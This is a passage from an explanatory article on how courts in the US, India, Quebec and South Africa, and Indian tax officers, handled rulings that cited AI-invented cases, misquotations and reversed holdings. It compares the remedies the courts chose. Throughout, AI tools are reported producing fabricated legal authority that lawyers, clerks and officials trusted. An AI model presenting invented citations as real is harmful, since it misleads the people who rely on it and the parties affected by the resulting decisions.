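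Unlike Payne's lawyer, Shahid caught the invented cases herself and pointed them out on appeal. Lynch did not respond to that argument. Of the 15 cases cited in Lynch's appeal brief, seven were invented and four were real but irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases, *Johnson v. Johnson*, to request attorney's fees for the appeal under a Georgia statute. The invented case contradicted the law, since the state's courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute does not allow such an award. The appeals court rejected the request and ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most it could impose.

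The invented cases also helped Shahid overcome a procedural problem. She had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the nonexistent cases in the order rebutted that presumption. The court vacated the order and required a new hearing, but it did not adopt Shahid's broader claim that the order was void. Courts elsewhere have differed on that question.

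### Lacey v. State Farm: a special master looks up the cases

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), invented cases nearly reached a ruling through a brief rather than a proposed order. Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, was serving as special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case. He had to settle a dispute over what evidence the insurer had to hand over. The plaintiff's firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, gave him a ten-page brief in which nine of 27 citations were wrong, according to Above the Law's *law firms use artificial intelligence to earn very real 31k sanction* (2025).

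A lawyer for the plaintiff used AI to produce an outline containing false material and sent it to another firm, K&L Gates, which worked it into the brief. Wilner found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research, according to techyes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research*. When he raised his doubts, K&L Gates submitted a revised brief that still contained invented citations and quotations.

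Wilner wrote that the brief had "affirmatively misled" him. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) quotes the passage in which he recalled being "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looking them up to learn more, only to find that they did not exist. He had almost put them into an order. He discovered the problem because he wanted to read the cases, not because he was checking whether they were real. A judge who has to explain a precedent in an order has a practical reason to read it. Scott had less reason to do so, because Leslie's draft already explained each case.

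Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100: $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 toward the insurer's costs, as Mealey's reported in *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors* (2025). He also struck the brief from the record and denied the plaintiff's request for evidence.

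## An Indian insolvency ruling: two tribunals rely on invented precedents

The invented cases in *Payne* and *Shahid* seem to have reached the judges through lawyers' drafts, but those in an Indian insolvency case seem to have come from a tribunal's own research. The National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai relied on six faulty precedents, and an appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the errors. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of India set both decisions aside without considering whether the result was right. Courts in Andhra Pradesh, Quebec and Johannesburg also had to decide that year whether a ruling that cites invented authority can stand, and they reached different answers.

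The dispute concerned loans from Jammu and Kashmir Bank to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company, which another company, Essel Infraprojects, had guaranteed. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the tribunal to start insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed on 28 August 2024. It put a professional in charge of Essel and declared a moratorium, which shielded the company from most legal claims.

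Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, made two arguments on appeal, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). The first was that Essel's liabilities had moved to another company through a demerger, in which a company splits off part of its business, followed by a merger. The second was that the bank had given up the guarantee, because a November 2017 letter renewing the loans did not mention it.

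The appeal tribunal rejected both arguments on 11 September 2025. It relied on clause 8 of the guarantee, under which the "absorption" or "amalgamation" of Essel would not end its liability. LiveLaw's *Corporate Debtor's Liability As Guarantor Remains Unaffected By Internal Adjustments* gives two more of the tribunal's reasons. The 2017 letter kept all the existing terms in force, and Essel asked the following month to be released from the guarantee, which would have been unnecessary if the guarantee had already ended.

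The appeal tribunal also repeated the six supposed Supreme Court decisions that the Mumbai tribunal had cited to show that the guarantee survived. According to Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment*, Singh's counsel, Madhavi Divan, told the Supreme Court that the tribunal had relied on "hallucinated" judgments. The bank did not dispute this, and the justices looked up the citations themselves.

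| Decision the tribunal cited | What the justices found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The citation belongs to another case, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Correct citation, invented paragraph |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Correct citation, invented paragraph |
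| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | No such citation |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications* | No such citation |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | No such citation |

The bank said in an affidavit that its counsel had not cited these decisions and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an interest in clearing its lawyers, but the justices recorded no evidence against its account. They remarked that courts today implicitly trust the lawyers who cite precedents to them, and that checking every one would be a hardship. If the affidavit is right, neither point explains what happened here, because the appeal judges had trusted another tribunal and had only six citations to check.

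### The "iota" rule and the guarantee clause

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe announced "zero tolerance" for invented precedents. A ruling that relies on them is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they did not directly affect the outcome. A higher court must set it aside even if only "an iota of fake or hallucinated material" entered the decision-making. A lawyer who cites such material without checking it commits misconduct, and a judge who relies on it commits "a serious lapse". The justices told the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to form a committee and set out disciplinary consequences. They did not ban courts from using AI.

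The facts did not require so strict a rule. All six of the listed decisions were faulty, so the justices could have held only that a ruling "based on" invented material cannot stand, a narrower wording they also used near the end. A long judgment with forty real authorities and one invented quotation would probably survive under that wording, but not if the "iota" wording is taken literally.

The phrase "no decision" is not quite literal, because the justices also wrote that such a decision "has to be set aside". This suggests that the parties must obey it until a higher court acts. If the tribunal's order had never had any legal force, Essel could have ignored it without appealing.

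The best argument for the rule is that nobody can reliably reconstruct what a tribunal would have decided after reading real cases. A higher court that asks whether the invented cases made a difference has to guess, and it may supply reasons that the tribunal never had. The losing side would then have had only one real hearing instead of two. A strict rule avoids the guesswork and gives judges a strong reason to look up the cases they cite.

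Clause 8 does not quite settle whether the guarantee survived. The words that the justices quoted cover absorption and amalgamation but do not mention a demerger, which was the first step in Singh's argument. Someone still had to decide whether the clause covered a demerger, and real precedents might have helped. The appeal tribunal had decided that question for reasons that did not depend on the six citations. If the guarantee did survive by its own terms, the tribunal needed no precedent to say so, and sending the case back would only postpone the same result. The Supreme Court heard brief arguments on the merits from both sides but expressed no opinion on them.

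The justices sent the case back to the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai, asked it to decide preferably within two weeks, and told both sides to leave things as they were in the meantime. The tribunal issued its new order, *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), on 24 August, more than seven weeks later. According to Insolvency Tracker's *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects*, the tribunal again started insolvency proceedings over a default of 874.3 million rupees and rejected an argument that Essel's guarantee had ended.

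The bank therefore obtained the same result almost exactly two years after the first order. Most of that time went on the appeals, which Singh might have brought anyway. IBBI's *Essel Infraprojects Limited*, the Indian insolvency regulator's page on the case, lists a stay by the Supreme Court from 22 September 2025, more than nine months before the ruling. If the Supreme Court had upheld the result on 2 July instead of returning the case to Mumbai, the bank would have had its result 53 days sooner and Essel's side would have had no new order to appeal. This was a modest setback, but by the bank's own account it was not at fault. The same result would also be expected if the contract, rather than the precedents, had decided the case from the start.

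### Gummadi Usha Rani: the right law from invented cases

A few months earlier, the Andhra Pradesh High Court had taken nearly the opposite view. The case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, is a property dispute in Vijayawada that began in 2019. The trial court sent an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site for the court, to report on the property. The defendants asked the court to throw out the report, arguing that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not taken a surveyor along, although the High Court had directed this. On 19 August 2025 the trial judge refused, citing four decisions that do not exist. The records of both higher courts give the year of one of them as 1071.

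The trial judge almost certainly introduced the four decisions herself, although Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, wrote that a litigant had cited them. The Andhra Pradesh High Court asked the judge to explain the citations, and its ruling records her reply. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the decisions it displayed were genuine and put them in her order. When she later searched law journals and official databases, she could not find them. Her account is first-hand and damaging to herself, and the High Court accepted it. The database Indian Kanoon lists the High Court's ruling as *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026), apparently because it quotes an English case against that regulator.

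Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari nevertheless upheld her order. In his view, citing invented decisions does not invalidate an order if it states the law correctly and the judge applied that law correctly to the facts. A higher court should set aside an order that misstates the law, or one in which relying on AI led the judge to misapply it.

Tilhari then checked the order against real precedents. In *Bandhua Mukti Morcha* (1984), the Supreme Court had held that a commissioner's report is preliminary evidence that the parties may dispute. In a 2022 decision, it had held that such a report may help a court but does not bind it. The trial judge had said much the same. She had left the defendants free to cross-examine the commissioner at trial, so Tilhari found that her order had not harmed them.

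There are good reasons for this approach. Appeals exist mainly to correct wrong results, and a judge who cites the wrong case for a sound principle has not deprived anyone of a legal right. The suit was already more than six years old, and the trial judge had settled only a preliminary question about evidence. A second hearing on that question would have delayed the trial without giving the defendants any argument they could not raise there.

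The defendants appealed, and the Supreme Court of India disagreed with Tilhari. On 27 February 2026, the same two justices who later decided Singh's case issued an interim order in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). They declared that basing a decision on invented judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report. Their July ruling does not mention *Gummadi*, but its "iota" rule is incompatible with Tilhari's test. Supreme Court rulings bind every other court in India, so his test is very unlikely to survive there, though it remains a useful statement of the opposing view.

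### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec: an arbitrator's only authorities

In Quebec, invented legal authorities appeared in an arbitration award, a ruling by a private decision-maker whom the parties choose. Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults in Montreal, claimed about C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for 23 months in which, it said, the health authority had not paid for available places. The contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days. The health authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association representing Osman, sent its notice on 1 August 2024. On 8 August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

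Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan first rejected their argument that the 90-day limit was illegal. Quebec law forbids contracts to change the statutory time limits for suing, but the province's Court of Appeal had ruled in 2012 that a clause requiring a building contractor to give notice within 120 days did not change those limits. Jeanniot could therefore have cited a real decision to support his conclusion. He could perhaps also have decided the other way, since another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

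The award cited five sources as its own legal support. Nobody could find the first, an article attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. The next three were court decisions that do not exist, and their reference numbers lead to unrelated cases. The last was an arbitration award that supposedly recognized a 30-day limit set by contract. The nearest real match was a tribunal decision about a 30-day limit set by statute, in Quebec's Labour Code. The award's other case law appeared only in summaries of the parties' arguments.

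Quebec courts cannot annul an arbitration award for an error of law. They can annul one if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, and Sheehan held that this procedure includes writing the award. The parties had chosen a particular person to decide, and the arbitrator had delegated that authority. The health authority objected that only an expert could establish the use of AI. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, and that the citations met that standard.

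The invented citations may not show, as Sheehan inferred, that Jeanniot delegated the decision to AI. Jeanniot might have decided for himself that the claim was late and used AI only to find support. Sheehan's stronger point is that deciding and giving reasons are hard to separate. He quoted an earlier Court of Appeal judgment on how judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons for it. An arbitrator who reads real cases may find one that doesn't fit his conclusion, which can't happen if he relies on a list of invented cases that all support it.

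Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Under his ruling, a court has to consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award. Limited use of AI, or an invented citation on a minor issue, might therefore lead to a different result. He left open whether a court hearing an ordinary appeal could uphold a correct decision despite such a breach. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) describes the case as the first in Canada to deal with a decision-maker's own use of AI.

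### The Khaba judgment: the same order on real law

Three judges in Johannesburg had to deal with a faulty judgment while two children were in the middle of a school year. The children's divorced father had agreed to pay for private schooling but fell behind on the fees. In November 2025 he asked the High Court to move them to a public school. Acting Judge Themba Khaba (named in Broughton 2026, *South Africa*) ordered that they stay at their school. The father's attempt to appeal suspended that order. On 24 March 2026 Khaba refused him permission to appeal. He also brought the order into force in the meantime, which South African law allows only in "exceptional circumstances" and where irreparable harm would otherwise follow.

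Shortly before an urgent appeal against that second ruling was heard, the father's lawyers pointed out 11 faulty citations in the ruling. The mother's lawyers agreed with the list, and a senior law librarian confirmed it. Judge Ingrid Opperman listed the errors in a 12-row table in the High Court of South Africa's *F[…] J[…] […]L v T[…] G[…] O[…]* (2026), whose title gives only the family's initials. Two of the rows concern the same wrong citation. Most of the errors are wrong references for real cases, or quotations pieced together from other judgments. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* notes that one case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, does not exist and that Khaba cited it five times.

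In his judgment, Khaba attributed some of the references to the mother's junior counsel, K. Mitchell, but both sides agreed that she had supplied none of them. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of *Lubbe* but made no finding, because Khaba had not yet had a chance to explain himself.

All three judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026, for different reasons. Judge Wright, with Judge Mahosi's agreement, found it correct and declined to discuss AI. He noted that both sides accepted that the errors did not make the order void. The father's lawyers had reason to accept this, since he could appeal only if there was an order to appeal against.

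Opperman quoted the Indian "iota" passage at length but did not set the order aside. She reasoned that invented cases "are not law", because other people must be able to find and check the law. The father was therefore entitled to a decision under existing law, which the appeal court had the power to give. She went through the requirements again using real precedents. In her view, the father had caused the crisis himself when he stopped paying the fees while his application to reduce his payments was pending. She also gave weight to the children's friendships, their wish to stay and the switch to Afrikaans they would have faced at the public school after years of schooling in English.

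Opperman's method gives the losing side reasons that rest on real law, without another round of hearings. For the older child, who was in his last year of primary school, a new hearing might have taken up much of the disputed time. She separately referred Khaba to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, over his conduct. She added that if she could have concluded that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing.

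The two opinions also show why it can be harder than it sounds to establish that "the law was correct anyway". Wright took "exceptional" to mean sufficiently important to the children, even if their situation was common. Opperman thought this conflicted with a Supreme Court of Appeal decision that required the circumstances to be unusual. Several of Khaba's faulty citations concerned this phrase. The order survived on either reading, but an order based on weaker facts might not have.

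### When a ruling should survive

The courts disagreed partly because they had different powers. Sheehan could not decide whether Osman's claim was late, so he had to either annul the award or leave Osman bound by reasons that had no real authority behind them. Opperman and Tilhari could test the results against real law. The Supreme Court of India could probably have done the same, since the dispute depended largely on documents and both sides had addressed the merits.

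Opperman's approach seems the best of the four when a higher court can decide the question from the papers. It is less suitable when the first judge had to weigh witnesses or exercise personal judgment, because an appeal court working from a transcript cannot easily do that again. In *Payne*, where the trial judge could act as a "thirteenth juror", the Supreme Court of Georgia sent the case back.

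One advantage of the strict Indian rule over the gentler approaches is that it rewards people who find invented authorities. The defendants in *Gummadi* exposed four of them and lost in the High Court. The father in Johannesburg exposed eleven and had to pay the mother's legal costs. If a party gains nothing by showing that a judge cited invented cases, few lawyers will spend their clients' money looking them up. Courts could encourage these checks with less disruption by letting the party who finds invented cases recover its costs even when the ruling stands.

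The "iota" rule would also give any losing party a reason to search a long judgment for a single invented quotation, however minor, and the winner would bear the delay even if it had no part in the mistake. It may also be impossible to tell which errors count. The Indian rule applies to "fake or hallucinated" material, but most entries in Opperman's table are real cases with wrong references or misplaced quotations, which a careless person can produce without AI. Under Sheehan's approach, a court would ask how much of the reasoning depended on the faulty citation, which it can usually work out from the judgment itself.

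## A Mississippi injunction: a federal judge's own orders

In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal trial court in southern Mississippi signed an order that stopped the state from enforcing a new law. The order attributed phrases to the law that do not appear in it. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used an AI tool on the draft. Neither side sees a draft that a judge's staff writes, so only the chambers could have caught these errors before Wingate signed the order. In *Payne*, by contrast, the defense had two weeks to read the prosecutor's draft before the judge issued her order.

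The law, House Bill 1193, restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), schools may not require diversity training, run offices or courses that promote certain concepts defined in the act, or favor people by race or sex in hiring. A school that breaks the law twice and does not correct the first violation within 30 days loses state funds until it complies.

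Teachers, professors, students, parents and organizations sued in June 2025. On 20 July Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the judge considers a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. To get either, plaintiffs normally have to show that they will probably win and that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, later reviewed the errors in that order. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) summarizes its findings. Wingate had named 11 people and organizations as plaintiffs, including the Mississippi Library Association, though none had ever joined the case. He had also listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. He wrote that the law had already led three colleges or universities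 to cancel diversity programs, but no evidence supported this. He also cited sworn statements from four people who "may not even exist".

The misquotations of the act came closest to an invented rule. Wingate attributed four phrases to the act that it does not contain: "critical race theory", "institutional bias", and two phrases about stereotyping and scapegoating people by race or sex. The last two appear in President Trump's 2020 executive order on diversity training, so a model could easily have reproduced them as typical wording for such a law. These mistakes were serious because a judge deciding whether to block a law has to start from its words. The missing witnesses and canceled programs mattered because they were supposed to be evidence of harm.

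### The corrected order

Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, according to the Clarke County Tribune. The state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate on 22 July to clarify or correct the order. The next day he replaced it with a version backdated to 20 July and took the original off the public docket. On 1 August he refused the state's request to restore the original to the record and called the mistakes "clerical".

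The corrected version still cited a nonexistent Fourth Circuit decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists wrong parties, misquotations, unsupported facts and unknown witnesses in its summary of the state's motion, but no invented case. Wingate's staff may therefore have corrected the errors the state had found without checking the rest of the order.

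### CorMedix: an opinion that other lawyers had already cited

Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion on 23 July 2025, the same day Wingate replaced his order. Investors had sued CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company, alleging that it had misled them about its chances of getting US approval for DefenCath, a solution that helps prevent catheter infections. CorMedix asked Neals to dismiss the suit, and on 30 June he refused.

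His opinion reported the opposite outcome for three real cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals wrote, for example, that the court in *In re Intelligroup Securities Litigation* had held executives responsible for certifying their company's reports while knowing of serious control failures. That court had dismissed the suit and declined to infer knowledge from the certifications. Neals also attributed at least five quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and two more to the defendants, who were not alleged to have made those statements.

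The error about *Intelligroup* made the law look more favorable to investors than it was, which made the opinion attractive to other plaintiffs. Before Neals withdrew it, the plaintiffs' lawyers in another investor suit against a biopharmaceutical company had cited it in a notice of supplemental authority, which a party files to alert the judge to a new decision after submitting its main arguments. Lawyers from the firm Cooley pointed out some of the errors, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would withdraw the notice.

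That second suit was almost certainly *In re Outlook Therapeutics*, in the same New Jersey court. In a letter to Neals on 22 July, more than three weeks after losing their motion, CorMedix's lawyers named it as a parallel case in which the parties were already arguing about the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) excerpts the letter. The attempt to reuse the opinion may well have exposed its errors, because the new opponents had a strong reason to read the cases it cited.

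Lawyers expect an opponent's brief to be one-sided, and careful ones check it. They usually assume that a judge or clerk has read the cases cited in an opinion, so later readers tend to rely on the judge's description of them. An opinion also gives an invented rule a real source. Until 23 July, a lawyer could truthfully write that Neals had read *Intelligroup* as a ruling against executives who signed such certifications. A search for Neals's opinion would have confirmed this, and only a reader who went back to *Intelligroup* itself would have found the mistake.

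Wingate's first order was public for only three days, and the reports on it mention no other court or litigant that cited it. State officials still had to obey it during that time.

CorMedix's lawyers did not ask Neals to reconsider. In the 60-page replacement opinion of 19 August, Neals (2025) again refused to dismiss the suit. This is only weak evidence that the errors had been harmless, because Neals had already announced the same conclusion.

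### Senator Grassley's inquiry

On 6 October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. In the letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) listed the wrong parties, misquotations, unsupported facts and unknown witnesses in the judge's order. Grassley (2025) asked Neals eight questions, including which AI tools Neals's staff had used, who had reviewed the draft and why the original was no longer public. The judges replied two weeks later through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's central support agency.

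| | Wingate | Neals |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law clerk | A law school intern |
| Tool | Perplexity, an AI search service | ChatGPT |
| Use, according to the judge | Summarizing public material on the docket as a basis for a draft | Legal research |
| Chambers' rule on AI at the time | None mentioned in his reply | A ban, communicated only verbally |
| Step skipped | The usual levels of review, including cite-checking software | The same |
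| Time before removal | 3 days | 23 days |
| Main change afterward | A second clerk reviews every draft, and a printed copy of each cited case accompanies the final one | A written ban and stricter review |

Both judges wrote that staff had docketed an early draft by mistake. Their letters (Wingate 2025; Neals 2025) share several passages almost word for word, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Perhaps the judges worked from common advice. Given the overlap, the letters should not count as independent evidence that the same accident happened twice, though their accounts of who used which tool are specific and unflattering enough to be believable.

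Wingate's letter does not mention *Cousins*, and his explanation does not account for the citation. He blamed the errors on posting a draft that had skipped review, but *Cousins* was still in the version that replaced the draft. Either the replacement had skipped review too, or the reviewers missed an invented case. He also said the clerk used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to summarize the docket, which does not readily explain a case that does not exist. The tool may have added *Cousins* without being asked, or the clerk may have used it for more than a summary.

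He also defended the word "clerical", writing that it meant staff had failed to confirm certain information, not that the legal reasoning was wrong. That description is reasonable for the wrong party names, but less so for the false quotations from the law being challenged.

Printing every cited case should prevent another fake citation like *Cousins*, because a clerk can't print a nonexistent decision from Westlaw. It would not expose a misquoted statute or an imaginary witness, so Wingate depends on the second clerk to catch those by checking the draft against the act and the case file. Neals already had a ban when his intern used ChatGPT, and so did the intern's law school. A written ban removes the excuse of not knowing about it, but only a review of the draft can catch someone who ignores it.

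Grassley had also asked both judges to restore the original rulings to the docket, and neither agreed. They said they did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite a faulty draft. The *Outlook* episode shows that this was a real risk. But removing a ruling also removes the evidence of what went wrong, and the judge who decides to remove it is the one whose work is in question. In both cases, a copy remained in the record because the defendants' lawyers had attached one to a filing. A court could keep the text public and mark every page as withdrawn, much as Castel watermarked the *Varghese* opinion, though legal databases would have to preserve the warning.

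The docket in each case recorded that a ruling had been removed. Wingate's staff noted the replacement, but the appeals court found no explanation for it. In footnote 13 of his August opinion, Neals disclosed that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", though the footnote does not mention the false quotations or AI. Grassley wrongly complained that the August opinion made no mention of the withdrawn one. His letter also wrongly attributes the CorMedix case to Wingate in a footnote, and Wingate's reply twice gives the wrong year in the Mississippi case number, but small errors like these are a poor test for AI use.

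In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley commended both judges for acknowledging their mistakes and called for permanent rules to replace the judiciary's interim guidance of 31 July 2025. He was less forgiving in a later speech, published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, in which he argued that a judge can't blame an intern or a clerk, just as a lawyer can't blame a paralegal. Law professors quoted in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* expected neither judge to be disciplined.

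### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

Wingate then granted a preliminary injunction, and the state appealed. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeals judges asked at oral argument whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's court to assign the case to another judge.

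Judge Jerry Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, and spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read House Bill 1193 and which law to apply. The panel did not decide whether the act is constitutional. Appeals courts often vacate injunctions for such legal errors, whether or not AI was involved. The inventions that Robinson and Arrington describe were in the restraining order and its corrected version, not in the injunction under appeal. The misread precedents alone could therefore probably have justified vacating the injunction, while the inventions mainly help to explain the change of judge.

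The Fifth Circuit rarely takes a case away from a judge, and it has two tests for doing so. Under the first, it mainly considers whether the judge could set aside views already expressed. Under the second, it considers whether an observer could reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Smith found that Wingate's case met both. He called the proceedings "a botch job" and wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda".

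The inventions are weak evidence of such an agenda and much stronger evidence of carelessness. Most of them favored the plaintiffs, but a model helping to draft an order that grants a request will tend to produce support for granting it, whatever the judge's politics. Wingate's conduct afterward is a better reason for reassignment, because he backdated the replacement, removed the original from public view and declined to restore it. The appeals judges wrote that they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had filed a copy of the original.

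Only two of the three judges endorsed that criticism. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case. She added that the next judge should make sure teachers can still teach students not to discriminate, as described in Title VII, the federal law on workplace discrimination.

The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. Williams (2026) reports in *Mississippi DEI ban in public schools can take effect* that parts of the law can now take effect, so the plaintiffs are harmed most. Nothing suggests that they supplied the false material, and the state consulted them before asking Wingate to correct it. They can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Otherwise, they will have to seek a new injunction from a judge who now has ten pages of instructions from the panel.

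## Tax officers and prosecutors who acted on law that did not exist

Tax officers, like judges, issue binding decisions that cite precedents. The company KMG Wires had declared taxable income of 30.9 million rupees, which an Indian tax officer raised to 279.1 million on 27 March 2025. The officer supported most of the increase with three court decisions that do not exist. The Bombay High Court quashed the assessment on 6 October.

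The officer worked for the National Faceless Assessment Centre. In a "faceless" assessment, the officer and the taxpayer never meet. The officer may be in another city, and notices, replies and the final order go through an online portal. India introduced the system largely to reduce opportunities for bribery, but it also leaves the taxpayer little chance to notice, in conversation, that the officer has missed a document.

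The officer missed a supplier's reply, according to the court's order, reprinted in *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025). KMG had recorded purchases of 21.6 million rupees from Dhanlaxmi Metal Industries. On 4 March the department asked Dhanlaxmi for details by the next day. Dhanlaxmi confirmed the sales on 8 March and sent about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. Nineteen days later, the officer disallowed the purchases and wrote that the supplier had not replied.

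In court, the department argued that its inspectors had found no such business at the supplier's address, though a security guard told them that copper work had been done there a year and a half earlier. The inspectors' finding is weak evidence against the purchases, because the assessment covered the year to March 2023 and the guard may have been describing that period, depending on when the inspectors came.

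The invented decisions concerned a much larger item, the 226.6 million rupees in loans from KMG's directors, which made up 91% of the increase. Section 68 of the Income Tax Act allows the department to treat money credited in a company's books as taxable income if the company cannot explain its source. The officer added to KMG's income the "peak balance", the highest amount it owed its directors during the year, including money it already owed when the year began. The three decisions supposedly allowed him to include that earlier debt. KMG's lawyer told the court that several High Courts, including Bombay's, had ruled that section 68 does not cover it. If so, the officer had applied an invented rule that contradicted the actual law.

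By then the department had apologized for overlooking the supplier's reply, and on 22 September it had issued a correction for the three citations. It still maintained that the loan addition was right, even without those precedents.

The judges quashed the assessment because KMG had not received a fair hearing. The officer had ignored the supplier's evidence, had not warned KMG about the loan addition and had not shown how the figure was reached. These failures might well have been enough to quash the assessment even if the three decisions had been real. The judges suspected that the decisions came from AI but had no direct evidence, and they wrote that the officer should show their source. They did not rule on whether KMG owed the tax.

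The court ordered a new assessment by the end of 2025, with a personal hearing and at least seven days' notice of any precedent the officer planned to cite. The notice gives the taxpayer time to look up a decision before the officer relies on it. The court awarded KMG no costs, although the company had also had to file an ordinary appeal to avoid missing the deadline.

News reports have confused the assessed income with the tax demanded. Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* refers to a "₹27.91-crore tax demand" but later correctly describes the same figure as assessed income. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) describes the figure correctly throughout. The court's order does not state how much tax the department demanded.

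### Two cases on goods and services tax in Gujarat

In 2026, the Gujarat High Court dealt with two similar orders about India's goods and services tax (GST). In the first case, Marhabba Overseas had raised four procedural objections in a statement dated 22 September 2025. A senior officer of the central GST department rejected them four days later, citing at least one precedent against each. TaxGuru's *Marhabba Overseas Private Limited Vs Union of India & Ors* reprints the court's order, which describes what the company's lawyer found when he looked up the precedents.

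| Marhabba's objection | Decision the officer cited | What the lawyer found |
|---|---|---|
| The department did not supply the documents it relied on | *Coastal Container Transporters Association* | Real case with a wrong page number, about how to classify a service |
| The department skipped a required preliminary notice | *NKAS Service v. Union of India*, Madras High Court | No such decision; the Jharkhand High Court decided a case brought by NKAS, in the taxpayer's favor |
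| The department reopened an investigation too late | *Flock India* | Real case about classification and refunds |
| The company had too little time to respond | *Rajasthan State Chemical Works*, Gujarat High Court | A Supreme Court decision about the meaning of a manufacturing process |

The court accepted these points and called the officer's reasoning "flawed and deceptive". It thought the officer had followed AI-generated citations without reading the judgments. The *NKAS* citation was the worst of the four because it presented a ruling for a taxpayer as a ruling against the taxpayer. The court granted Marhabba interim relief and asked the government's lawyer to address what officials should have to do before citing a precedent, with a deadline of 12 March 2026.

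The second case concerned Faiz Enterprise, a firm in Surat whose GST registration a state tax officer canceled on 15 December 2025. A business needs this registration to charge the tax and issue valid tax invoices. The officer refused to restore it in March, and a higher official rejected Faiz's appeal in May, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). The High Court quashed all three decisions on 20 August 2026.

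*Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments* (Kanoi, 2026) lists the three precedents the officer relied on. One, *State of Gujarat v. Aarbee Structures*, does not exist. The other two are real decisions, but their citations were wrong and they had no bearing on the dispute. The officer, who was still on probation, apologized, admitted using AI to draft the order and blamed his inexperience. His inexperience explains the mistake, but it does not explain why the appeal failed to correct it.

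The Supreme Court of India had ruled in July that decisions based on invented precedents cannot stand, and the state did not defend the orders against Faiz. Two days before the hearing, its tax department issued instructions to all its divisions, which Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* summarizes. An officer who uses AI must now:

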